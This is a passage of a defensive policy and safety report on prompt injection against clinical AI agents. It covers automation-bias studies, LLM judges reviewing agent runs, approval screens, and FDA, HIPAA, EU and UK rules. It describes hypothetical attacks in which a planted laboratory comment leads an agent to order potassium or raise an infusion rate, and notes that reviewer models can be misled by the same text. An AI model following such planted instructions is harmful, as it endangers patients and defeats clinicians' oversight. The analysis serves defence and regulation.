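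Links to sources help only if the sources are sound. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer 16 dermatology questions each. The physicians first answered alone, then could change their answers after seeing one from CORA, a system that cites guidelines, textbooks and case reports. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

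The physicians also judged whether the citations supported CORA's answer. In 48 decisions, the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%) when no citation seemed to support CORA's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (34.8%) when one did.

These groups are small, and physicians who were already unsure may have been readier to see support, so the citations may not explain the whole difference. Nobody was attacking the physicians, but someone who can plant text in a guideline can deliberately supply this kind of support. In Ann's case, the agent could cite the laboratory comment, and the citation would be accurate.

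### Physicians and wrong advice

People tend to accept automated advice even when other information contradicts it, which researchers call automation bias. In a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with optional advice from GPT-4o. All had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output. For half the physicians, the researchers put errors into the advice on three of the cases.

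In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, physicians given some erroneous advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70% of the participants consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. Since some physicians never looked at the advice and half of the cases contained no errors, the effect of reading a wrong answer was probably larger.

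Experience only partly protects clinicians from following wrong AI suggestions. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammograms with suggested ratings, supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

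For prompt injection, the relevant figure is how often physicians give in when the AI's advice is wrong. In Chanda and colleagues' study, that was 17 of 48 (35%). *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) gives a lower figure, but its total includes assessments in which the AI was right. In that experiment, pathology experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images, and wrong AI advice made them abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%). If we count Chanda and colleagues' results the same way, correct answers became wrong in 23 of 736 decisions (3%).

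Time pressure did not make the pathology experts give in more often, but their errors were larger.

Wrong advice was far more common in all of these experiments than it is likely to be on a ward. If one draft order in 10,000 came from an injection and a doctor signed 40 drafts a day, the doctor would see a malicious one about every 250 working days. By then the doctor would have seen thousands of drafts that gave no reason for suspicion, whereas the radiologists' trust was based on only ten good suggestions.

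Some changes to how software presents advice help. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a similar trial with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings from three other language models. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other half (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

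The traffic light might work less well against an injection. In the trial, only the advice contained the errors, but in a hospital the three other models might read the same chart as the agent, be misled by the same planted comment and show a green light.

*Trusting the Tool* (2026) also summarises research finding that human reviewers rely less on advice when they are asked to decide before seeing it. It reports that explanations reduce reliance only when checking the advice is easy compared with solving the problem alone, and can otherwise increase it. A physician can check Ann's potassium in seconds if the number is beside the order, but checking a recommendation based on ten years of notes could take an hour.

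### What physicians do with medication alerts

Ordering software already warns physicians about drug interactions and unusual doses. How they respond is useful evidence because it comes from routine work rather than experiments. AHRQ PSNet's *High-priority drug-drug interaction clinical decision support overrides*, a summary on a US government patient safety site, describes a 2020 study of more than 16,000 interaction alerts. Prescribers overrode nearly 96% of them. They overrode 87% of the high-priority alerts, and the researchers considered only 0.5% of those overrides appropriate. There were 5.1 adverse drug events for every 100 overrides.

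Doctors who override a warning may still act on it. *QT prolongation alerts lead to monitoring but rarely to therapeutic changes* covers 154 patients whose doctors overrode a warning about a heart-rhythm risk. The doctors rarely changed the treatment, but they did respond with monitoring, which may have been the right choice for many of them.

Alert design makes a large difference. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, studied a rule-based checker at an eye, ear, nose and throat hospital in Shanghai. The checker flagged 123,914 outpatient and emergency prescriptions in 2024.

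| Alert level | What the physician had to do | Prescriptions flagged | Share stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reminder | Nothing | 52,146 | 0.99% |
| Warning | Revise the prescription or give a reason | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Mandatory | Revise the prescription | 3,427 | 96.91% |

The three levels covered different problems, so the wording of the alert doesn't explain the whole difference. Even so, a reminder that a physician can ignore seems almost worthless.

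The kind of error also mattered. The hospital stopped 67.8% of flagged prescriptions with a wrong dose or frequency, but only 1.7% of those for a drug that didn't suit the patient's condition. Differences in alert level may explain some of this gap. Ann's potassium order would be in the second group because the dose is normal but the drug is wrong for her.

Pharmacists provided a second review for some warnings, but the software issued the prescription if they didn't respond within 30 seconds. An attacker's prescription could therefore go through if the pharmacist was too busy to respond. Pharmacists reviewed only 1,384 of the flagged prescriptions, about 1%. Physicians could also reject a pharmacist's refusal. They did so 60 times, and the hospital issued 58 of those prescriptions.

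Rules also catch only what someone has thought to include. Until April 2024, the Shanghai system flagged two to four prescriptions a month for the dose of a common nasal spray. Pharmacists then revised the rule for children aged 3 to 11, and in May the system flagged 3,022.

### Language models as reviewers

A hospital could have a second language model check every action, which no physician has time to do. Ghafouri tested six open-weight models in this role. She started with 193 correct runs of MedAgentBench tasks and made copies with one error each, for a total of 416 faulty runs. There were eight types of error:

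- an action on the wrong patient
- a dose ten times too high or too low
- a wrong unit
- a decision that contradicted a laboratory result
- a missing laboratory check
- a misreported value
- an order that the agent reported but never placed
- a wrong code for a test, drug or referral

A judge that flags everything would catch every error, so Ghafouri compared each faulty run with the correct run it came from:

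$$\Delta=\frac{b_{10}-b_{01}}{n}$$

Here n is the number of pairs, b₁₀ is the number in which the judge flagged only the faulty run, and b₀₁ is the number in which it flagged only the correct one. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that flags everything scores 0.

When the judges gave an overall verdict after seeing only the task and the final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct runs and could not tell faulty runs from correct ones. Many of the errors, such as skipping a blood test, don't change the final answer, so no judge could have detected them from the answer alone. The results below are averages for the six models when Ghafouri asked them to examine each step.

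| What the judges saw | Δ when the error left the final answer unchanged | Δ when it changed the answer | Correct runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The agent's tool calls as well | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
| The EHR's responses as well | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| The agent's reasoning as well | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

The EHR's responses helped greatly because they gave the judges something to compare the agent's actions with. The agent's reasoning didn't help overall, and it made misreported values harder to detect. In nine of 40 reviewed "safe" verdicts, the judge noted that a reported value contradicted the record but still approved the run.

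A program with fixed rules caught every decision that contradicted a laboratory result, the error in Ann's case, while a majority vote of the judges caught 85%. The program caught none of the wrong codes, all of which the judges caught. Together, the rules and the majority vote caught 97% of the errors.

Models with medical training were not necessarily better judges. MedGemma, a medical version of Google's Gemma 3, missed four of the nine tenfold overdoses, while the general version missed none.

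The 97% figure is weak evidence about false alarms, because Ghafouri had used the same rules to select the correct runs, so the rules could not flag any of those runs. False alarms would matter on a ward, because if 1% of actions were faulty, 75% of the best judge's warnings would be false.

More importantly, these were the kind of errors that happen by accident, and nobody had written text to deceive the judges. In an injection, the planted comment is in the EHR's response, which is the evidence that helped the judges most, so reading it would expose them to the attack. The 97% is therefore probably too high for attacks. A hospital could reduce this risk by giving the judges only numbers and codes, but they would then miss errors that only a comment reveals.

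*ClinGuard* (2026) describes a separate program that checks each change the agent proposes against the hospital's policies before the change is made. The program can also reduce what the agent may do on its own. It is a proof of concept that uses stored patient records, so its effect on live care is unknown.

### An approval screen for Ann Example

A physician reviewing Ann's potassium order needs to see the order itself and enough independent information to judge it. The screen could look like this, with an invented earlier result:

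| What the screen shows | For Ann Example | How it helps |
|---|---|---|
| The exact action | Start potassium chloride into a vein at 10 mmol per hour | The agent's message may not match the order |
| Source data | Potassium 5.6 mmol/L today, high; 4.4 last week | The physician can judge the order without the agent's summary |
| Origin of the request | The doctor asked for a review of results; potassium treatment appears only in a laboratory comment with no named author | An instruction from someone else becomes visible |
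| Change from current treatment | Ann receives no potassium now | A new treatment stands out from a routine renewal |
| Rules it breaks | Intravenous potassium requires a recent result below 3.5 | The physician sees the conflict before signing |

Ordinary software should fill in the screen directly from the order and the record, because an agent that has followed the planted comment could enter false information. The agent's explanation should appear only after the physician has looked at the data. If the hospital enforces the potassium rule strictly, the physician would see this screen only when asking for an exception.

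The origin of the request is the hardest information to provide. FHIR's Provenance and AuditEvent resources can record where data came from and what software did with it. These records can show that the agent opened the laboratory comment, but not that the comment caused the order.

*Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* (2026) suggests removing results from a chart to see which ones an agent relied on. A hospital could test comments the same way. If the agent stops ordering potassium when the laboratory's comment is hidden, the comment probably caused the order. The hospital would need to repeat the test a few times because a model's answers vary. A disappearing order would be a reason to read the comment, but it wouldn't prove an attack, because genuine comments also change treatment.

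The screen gives little protection against a falsified result, although a sudden drop from last week's 4.4 might make the physician suspicious. It's also unclear how well busy physicians would use such a screen. *Auditable Clinical Support with Decision Agents* describes an agent that records the evidence behind each decision, but leaves the study of how clinicians use that record to future trials.

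### Which actions merit review

There is a good case for keeping human approval. Physicians using CORA corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones, so people and models together can do better than people alone. A physician can also examine Ann, and text hidden in a scanned letter doesn't directly affect someone who can't see it.

Each extra approval request leaves clinicians less attention for the others, and studies of alerts suggest that physicians soon dismiss requests that rarely matter. It therefore seems best for an agent to ask for approval only when a wrong action could do serious harm and no fixed rule can reliably identify it.

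| Action | Review |
|---|---|
| Reading the current patient's chart, or requesting one repeat blood test | None, within fixed limits |
| Starting, stopping or changing a drug | The physician approves each order |
| Adding a diagnosis to the record, or sending a message outside the hospital | A clinician approves the exact text |
| Ordering intravenous potassium, or breaking a dosing rule | The physician and a pharmacist both approve, and silence counts as refusal |
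| Opening or sending another patient's record during a one-patient session | None, because the software refuses it |

Requiring a pharmacist's answer for every urgent potassium order could delay treatment for a patient who needs it, so the hospital would need an emergency procedure. The software should record each use of that procedure, and an agent should never be able to start it.

A hospital can also test its reviewers by occasionally inserting a draft order with a known error, such as potassium for a patient whose potassium is already high, and having the software cancel the order if a physician signs it. This would measure how often physicians catch a bad order and give them a reason to expect one. The test drafts would take some of the physicians' time, and the hospital would have to be certain that the cancellation works.

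## What device, privacy and AI law requires

The legal requirements depend largely on whether the agent is a medical device. In the United States, a company usually needs the FDA's permission to sell a device that poses any significant risk, and if the device is connected, the company must also show that it is secure. If the agent isn't a device, the main federal duties concern the privacy and security of patient records. No law explicitly requires hospitals to test their reviewers or block unsafe potassium orders.

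### The US test for decision support

Under US law, software can be a device if its maker intends it for diagnosing or treating disease. In 2016 Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA (2026) explains how it reads this exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance it issued on 29 January. The guidance isn't binding, but it shows which products the agency intends to regulate. To be exempt, software has to meet four conditions:

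1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as the repeated readings of a glucose sensor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a test result in a chart or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

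In the guidance's examples, software that turns an analyser's electrical response into a potassium level is a device, but a potassium level already in the EHR is ordinary medical information. An agent can therefore read Ann Example's potassium level of 5.6 from her chart without becoming a device. It would probably become one if it analysed her hourly heart rate and oxygen readings for signs of deterioration, even if they were in the same chart.

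Here is how the test would probably apply to three agents:

| Agent | Likely status | Main reason | What could change the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises Ann's chart for her physician | Exempt | The FDA lists patient summaries among its exempt examples | The agent also interprets her scans, or raises an alarm about a life-threatening condition |
| Drafts an order for her physician to sign | Depends on the order | Offering several options is exempt, but directing one urgent treatment is not | How urgent the order is, and whether the physician can see the basis for it |
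| Changes the rate of her infusion pump | Device | The agent acts instead of advising | Taking away its control of the pump |

The agent that drafts orders is the hardest to classify. The FDA accepts software that offers a clinician a set of orders to choose from. One of its examples, which is close to Ann's case, is software that reads a hospital patient's daily blood chemistry and recommends several options for intravenous fluids.

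A recommendation for a single specific treatment normally counts as a directive, which makes the software a device. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. Its example is software that recommends one particular antibiotic for a clinician to consider. The FDA could change this enforcement policy more easily than Congress could change the exemption.

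This policy would probably apply to a draft order to repeat Ann's potassium test. It probably wouldn't apply to an urgent order for intravenous potassium, because the FDA thinks a clinician facing a critical, time-sensitive decision is unlikely to have time to review the basis for the advice. The FDA also expects automation bias to be worse when people have to act urgently. One agent could therefore be a device for some of its orders and not for others. The FDA has a separate policy for products that combine device and non-device functions.

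Many language-model agents may also have trouble meeting the condition that a clinician be able to review the basis for an order. The FDA recommends that software identify its inputs, describe how its developers built and validated it, and point out missing or unexpected data. In one of its examples, software that suggests follow-up after a mammogram is a device partly because it doesn't show which variables influenced the recommendation. An agent that has read a whole chart can list the documents it retrieved, but its account of which one led to the order may be wrong. A strict reading of the condition would therefore make most general-purpose drafting agents devices. But the FDA allows other ways of meeting it, and an agent that drafts only a few kinds of order from a few laboratory values could meet it fairly easily.

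The test is a poor guide to the risk of prompt injection because it depends on what the developer intends the software to do, and an attacker can exploit anything it is able to do. An agent sold only for writing summaries is probably exempt, even if its developer carelessly left it with a tool for sending messages. It would also read far more free text than an agent that controls a pump. The exemption therefore leaves some of the agents that are easiest to attack outside FDA oversight. There is still a case for the exemption, since people usually have more time to notice a false summary than a changed infusion rate.

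### Cybersecurity duties for devices

An agent that changes a pump's rate would almost certainly be a cyber device, the legal category for devices with software that can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has imposed special duties on the makers of such devices since 2023. When a maker applies to sell one, it has to provide:

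- a plan for finding and fixing vulnerabilities after the device is on sale, including a procedure for handling reports from outsiders
- processes that give reasonable assurance that the device and related systems are secure, with regular updates for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and faster ones for critical vulnerabilities
- a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the device

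The FDA's cybersecurity guidance, reissued in February 2026, recommends that device makers provide a threat model covering the whole system around the device, including the hospital's network and other connected equipment. It also recommends that they assume an attacker controls the network and can alter messages on it. That assumption covers an intruder who changes Ann's result in transit, but not a technician who types a malicious comment, so makers have to consider the comment separately.

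In its guidance, the FDA also recommends that device makers judge a security risk by its exploitability (how easily someone could take advantage of the weakness) instead of its historical probability. Makers can estimate the risk of an ordinary fault from past failures. If a battery has failed in one pump out of 10,000, they have a rough idea of how often it will fail again. Attacks don't follow this pattern, because an attacker who finds a weakness can use it repeatedly.

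The estimated risk of prompt injection depends heavily on whether the estimate is based on past incidents or on exploitability. There is no well-known case of an injection harming a patient, so an estimate based on history would be close to zero. An estimate based on exploitability would reflect that several people can write in the comment field, and that the attack may need little more skill than writing a convincing clinical note. Most of Kearns's attacks on the diagnosis through record fields still worked after his redesign, so a maker could not fairly call such a weakness hard to exploit unless other controls limited what the agent could do with the text.

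Section 524B does not mention prompt injection, and the guidance covers it only by implication. The implication is strong, because a maker that knows its device reads free text has no good reason to leave hostile text out of the threat model. But these duties were designed for conventional software, and some fit an agent badly. A component list would include the software libraries and perhaps the model, but it might leave out the tool descriptions and the collection of guidelines, both of which an attacker could use. A maker can patch a coding error, but no known update will completely stop a language model from following planted text. The only dependable fix may be to remove one of the agent's permissions, which customers may not welcome.

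### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper that deals with language models more directly, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it changes no policy. It also leaves open whether FDA has the legal authority to do what the paper discusses.

The FDA proposes to assess risk on two axes. One is how independently the software acts, and the other is how much harm could follow if someone relied on a wrong output. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, lists four levels of independence:

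1. The software gives information without directing anyone to act.
2. It directs someone to act.
3. It acts under a health professional's supervision.
4. It acts fully autonomously.

Summarizing Ann's results would be at the lowest level, and changing her pump's rate without asking would be at the highest. A draft order is harder to place because the agent writes it in the EHR, but it has no effect until the physician signs it. It probably belongs at the same level as software that directs someone to act, or just above.

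Examples in the FDA's discussion paper on generative AI medical devices show that more autonomous software is not always riskier. According to *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by the regulatory consultancy Innolitics, the FDA places advice on adjusting basal insulin high on its scale of consequences, even though the software only provides information. It also considers software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection less risky than software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

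According to *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), a summary by the law firm Hall Render, adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction may not change how directive it is. Companies therefore may not be able to present an instruction as information just by rewording it.

#### Agents and prompt injection in the paper

The FDA does not propose separate rules for agents. Some agents, such as those that only coordinate care or write documentation, may not be devices. But Hall Render reports that extra questions arise when an agent controls another medical device or takes a clinically significant action. The FDA asks how an agent's autonomy, tool use and human oversight should affect the standard it must meet.

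Innolitics lists ten elements that the FDA suggests makers could test before sale, and two of them apply to an agent like Ann's. One is whether the agent plans within safe limits, recognises errors from tools, and stops for a person before an irreversible action. The other is whether the device keeps to its intended scope, which explicitly includes prompt injection. A device also fails this second test if it refuses too many legitimate requests, which should discourage makers from using a model that refuses everything to pass.

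Naming the attack clearly improves on Section 524B, but the category seems too narrow. A test of scope should catch outside-task manipulation, such as getting an agent to send Ann's record to a stranger. It could miss within-task manipulation, because an agent that drafts a wrong order is still doing its job. Kearns's redesign also mostly failed to stop within-task manipulation. Makers would also need to test clinical accuracy using a set of records in which some contain planted text.

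The risk axes have a similar weakness. Lenz compares them to ISO 14971, the standard medical device makers use to rate risks by probability and severity of harm. In her reading, a more autonomous device is more likely to cause harm because its errors get less oversight. That is reasonable for accidental errors, but the February guidance's focus on exploitability is a better starting point for prompt injection. The discussion paper's axes remain useful for estimating how much damage a successful attack could do.

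#### Models that change after the FDA has reviewed them

A device maker often buys its language model from another company, which may update it at any time. An update could make the device more vulnerable to planted text even if the maker changes nothing. The FDA asks how makers should detect such updates. One idea is to rerun the benchmarks that the device passed before sale.

The FDA also suggests a voluntary master file, through which a model developer would give it confidential information about the model. According to Hall Render, this could include known failures, safeguards, commitments to announce updates, and whether audit logs are available. A device maker could then refer to the file in its own application. The FDA would not be approving the model by accepting the file, and the device maker would still have to show that the finished device was safe. Model developers may see little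 benefit in taking part. Innolitics quotes the FDA as acknowledging that they have "limited incentive to disclose" such information.

The paper's most contested idea is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in exchange for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get devices authorised and would benefit from a quicker route to market, strongly supports this, and its author has argued for it publicly since 2024. Lenz is more doubtful that anything will change, because the FDA has offered similar trade-offs before and has been reluctant to use them.

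Attackers invent new prompt injection methods after a device goes on sale, so no test before sale can cover them all. But monitoring finds a problem only after patients have been exposed to it, and an order caused by planted text looks much like an ordinary mistake. Repeating an old set of attacks would not reveal new ones either. Relying less on testing before sale and more on monitoring afterwards seems acceptable for software that only summarises charts, but not for an agent that can change an infusion within minutes. Before any patient depends on such an agent, it should have to withstand attackers who adapt to its defences.

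#### Reactions to the paper

The FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports considering independence and consequences together. The Chamber, which represents device makers, model developers and hospitals, also wants the FDA to keep software that doesn't meet the legal definition of a device out of the framework. That is a fair reading of the law, but it would leave many of the agents that read charts outside the framework's tests for prompt injection.

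Lawyers disagree about whether the FDA could adopt these ideas without Congress. Mondaq's *FDA's Generative AI Discussion Paper Signals A Break From The Past* argues that the approach would almost certainly require new legislation. Lenz thinks that the proposals for design and pre-sale testing fit existing processes, but that monitoring after sale may require new powers. Her narrower view seems more persuasive because the FDA already reviews test evidence for other devices.

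It could be a long time before any of this is binding. The FDA published a discussion paper on earlier kinds of AI in 2019, and the main guidance followed years later, according to Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Covington also notes that the FDA's new paper doesn't settle which software counts as a device, or how the two axes relate to the three existing risk classes. Rick Abramson, the head of the FDA's digital health centre, has said the goal is "formal policy guidance", according to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*.

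There are few precedents so far. MedTech Dive, a trade publication, reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics describes an apparent exception, a product from UpDoc that the FDA cleared in December 2025. It uses a language model to talk with the patient, with a fixed protocol operating underneath. The two accounts may both be right if the clearance rests mainly on the protocol or the product is not yet on sale. Security researchers recommend a similar separation between a language model and fixed rules, which suggests that careful design can also make regulatory clearance easier.

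### Patient records and the HIPAA Security Rule

US privacy law applies to agents that handle patient records, even if they are not medical devices. The Security Rule under HIPAA, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act, covers hospitals and the companies that handle electronic patient information for them. These companies normally include record vendors and AI suppliers that process charts for a hospital. Each needs a contract with the hospital requiring it to protect the information.

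Several of the rule's duties matter for an agent.

**Risk analysis.** The hospital must assess the risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its electronic patient information. Prompt injection can threaten all three by leaking a record, adding a false diagnosis or making the agent unusable. The rule doesn't mention prompt injection, but a hospital that connects an agent to its EHR without considering hostile text would struggle to call its analysis thorough.

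**Access.** Systems may give access only to people and software programs that have been granted it. Because the rule expressly covers software, a hospital should decide what an agent may open instead of letting it inherit all of a doctor's access. The rule also requires a unique identifier for each user. It doesn't specify whether an agent working for a doctor counts as a separate user, but it is safer to assume that it does and give it its own identifier.

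**Audit.** The hospital must record activity in systems that contain patient information and regularly review those records. The rule doesn't specify how detailed the records must be, so a log showing only that the agent opened Ann's potassium result might well satisfy it. An investigator would also need the comment the agent read and the tool calls it then made to tell an injection from a mistake.

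The Security Rule dates from 2003 and gives hospitals a lot of freedom. For example, they must encrypt data in transit only if doing so is reasonable and appropriate for them, and otherwise must document why it isn't. This is partly why a hospital can send laboratory results over its internal network unencrypted without automatically breaking the law.

In January 2025 the US Department of Health and Human Services proposed a much stricter version of the HIPAA Security Rule. It would make encryption and multi-factor authentication mandatory, with few exceptions, and require vulnerability scans every six months and penetration tests every year. Hospitals would also have to keep an inventory of their technology and a map of how patient information moves through it. The inventory might be the most useful requirement for agents, since many hospitals apparently have agents that nobody formally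 approved. As of October 2026, the revision still appears to be only a proposal. If the department published a final rule now, most of the duties would not apply for about eight months.

### Epic's gap in the audit trail

A hospital can have an audit system and still miss an intrusion. In October 2026 Epic, a large vendor of EHR systems, disclosed flaws in certain configurations of MyChart, its patient portal, that could have let someone view patient records without the access appearing in an audit trail. PYMNTS's *Epic's AI Security Test Exposes Untraceable Patient Data Access*, which summarises a New York Times report, says Epic found the flaws by testing its software with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model to learn how attackers might use open-source AI agents to reach confidential records.

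This was a problem with ordinary software, and the account involves no planted instructions. It matters for prompt injection because logs are often the only evidence of what an agent did. Suppose Ann's hospital suspects that a comment made an agent open another patient's chart. If the log shows no such access, the hospital would normally conclude that nothing happened, but with a flaw like Epic's it could be wrong.

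The gap would also make HIPAA's breach rules harder to apply. When someone views a record improperly, the hospital must generally notify the patient unless it can show a low probability that the information was compromised. A flaw alone is not a breach, but a hospital with incomplete logs may be unable to tell whether anyone exploited it.

Epic deserves some credit for looking for the flaws. The case also shows why a hospital shouldn't rely on a single log from its record vendor. The agent's own software can keep a separate log of every tool call, and the hospital can compare the two and investigate any access that appears in only one.

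### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has no direct equivalent of the US exemption for advice that a clinician can review. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is normally at least a class IIa device, on a scale from class I (lowest risk) to class III. The class is higher if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or death. An agent that drafts potassium orders would therefore probably be a device in the EU, even where the FDA would not regulate it. Software that controls a pump would generally be in at least the same class as the pump.

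It is less clear whether an agent that summarizes records is a device. Software that only stores records or performs a simple search is not, but an agent that selects the facts a doctor will base treatment on does considerably more than search.

The regulation requires makers to develop software according to the state of the art, including in information security, and to specify the protection the software needs against unauthorised access. Like Section 524B, it covers prompt injection only by implication.

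The EU's AI Act treats AI in a medical device as high-risk if the device needs an independent assessment before sale, as devices in class IIa and above generally do. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. It refers to several attacks specific to AI, including data poisoning and "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake". That last description fits a comment planted to mislead an AI agent well, although the article doesn't use the term prompt injection.

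The article also requires resilience against attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter a system's use or outputs. It makes more sense to read "unauthorised third parties" as covering anyone who steers the system without permission to do so, including a laboratory technician who is authorised to write comments but not to prescribe through the agent. A narrower reading would exclude most of the people who could write under Ann's potassium result.

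Hospitals can't rely on Article 15 of the AI Act yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed the duties for AI in products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028. The duties for high-risk uses that the Act lists separately, such as triage of emergency patients, apply from 2 December 2027. The requirements for medical devices may change again, because the European Commission proposed in December 2025 to move them to a different part of the Act, which would stop Article 15 from applying to them directly.

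The postponement delays the explicit duty to deal with attacks on the AI model, but the Medical Device Regulation already applies to devices. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, also requires hospitals to secure patient data in proportion to the risk, whether or not the agent is a device.

### The United Kingdom

Great Britain regulates medical devices under 2002 rules based on older EU law, while Northern Ireland largely follows the current EU regulation. The UK has no general AI law like the EU's. NHS England is stricter than the FDA about at least some summaries. In 2025 it advised that an AI scribe that uses generative AI to summarise a consultation probably counts as a medical device, while a tool that only transcribes speech probably doesn't.

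In England, the NHS also has one clinical safety standard for manufacturers of health software and another for organisations that deploy it. Both standards require a documented assessment of the clinical risks. Requiring both assessments is sensible for prompt injection, because the manufacturer knows how the agent handles text and the hospital knows who can write in its charts.

### Who is responsible when three companies or institutions share the path

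Suppose Ann's potassium later falls to 2.9 mmol/L, and she receives potassium through a pump at 10 mmol per hour. A device that contains an AI agent can change the rate to anything up to 20 mmol per hour without approval. Its maker built it on another company's general-purpose model, and the FDA authorised the finished product.

The maker instructs hospitals to send the agent only numerical results. Ann's hospital connects the whole laboratory message because that is easier, and the device accepts it without a warning. The model supplier then releases an update that makes the model more likely to follow planted text. A technician adds a comment claiming that a specialist has approved the maximum rate. The agent raises the rate to 20, and Ann develops an abnormal heart rhythm that staff must treat.

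| Who | What they controlled | What they should have done |
|---|---|---|
| Model supplier | The model and its updates | Warned the device maker about the update, and tested it against planted text |
| Device maker | The software around the model, the rate limits and the instructions | Made the device discard comments, and retested it when the model changed |
| Hospital | The connection to the laboratory, the agent's access and the logs | Followed the instructions, and included the agent in its risk analysis |

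The device maker should carry the largest share of the responsibility. It chose the model, decided how far the agent could raise the rate, and could have removed the comment field with a few lines of code. It should also have expected some hospitals to pass the whole message to the agent, because laboratory systems normally send messages whole. A written instruction is a weak control when software could have enforced the same rule. This fits the FDA's position in the discussion paper that a device's sponsor remains responsible for the finished product, including its configuration and the setting in which people use it.

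The hospital's share is also substantial, because it ignored an instruction that would have prevented the harm. Its share would be much smaller if the maker had advertised the agent's ability to read comments, and larger if the hospital had failed to install an update from the maker that blocked comments.

US device law places the main duties on whoever sells the finished device, so the model supplier is the hardest party to hold responsible under it. The supplier's responsibility depends mostly on its contract with the device maker. The maker would have a good claim if the supplier had promised to announce updates and didn't. Without such a promise, the maker took a considerable risk by building a pump controller on a model that could change without notice.

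The technician is also to blame for a deliberate act. That doesn't excuse the others, since cybersecurity rules exist to protect devices from deliberate acts.

This division is based on who could most easily have prevented the harm, and a court might disagree. In the United States, Ann's claim for compensation would depend mainly on state law. In the EU, a new product liability law will cover products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product and can also make the manufacturer of a defective component liable, so Ann might have a claim against the model supplier. Once its high-risk duties apply, the AI Act will also require providers of high-risk systems to have written agreements with their component suppliers.

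Responsibility for monitoring is also unsettled. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) reports that the FDA has asked how manufacturers, clinicians, hospitals and others should divide it. Until that is decided, the three organisations need to settle it by contract. In Ann's case, the supplier knows which version of the model was running, the device maker has the record of the agent's tool calls, and the hospital has the original laboratory message. Unless the contracts require each of them to keep this evidence and share it after an incident, an investigator may not be able to establish that the comment caused the change.
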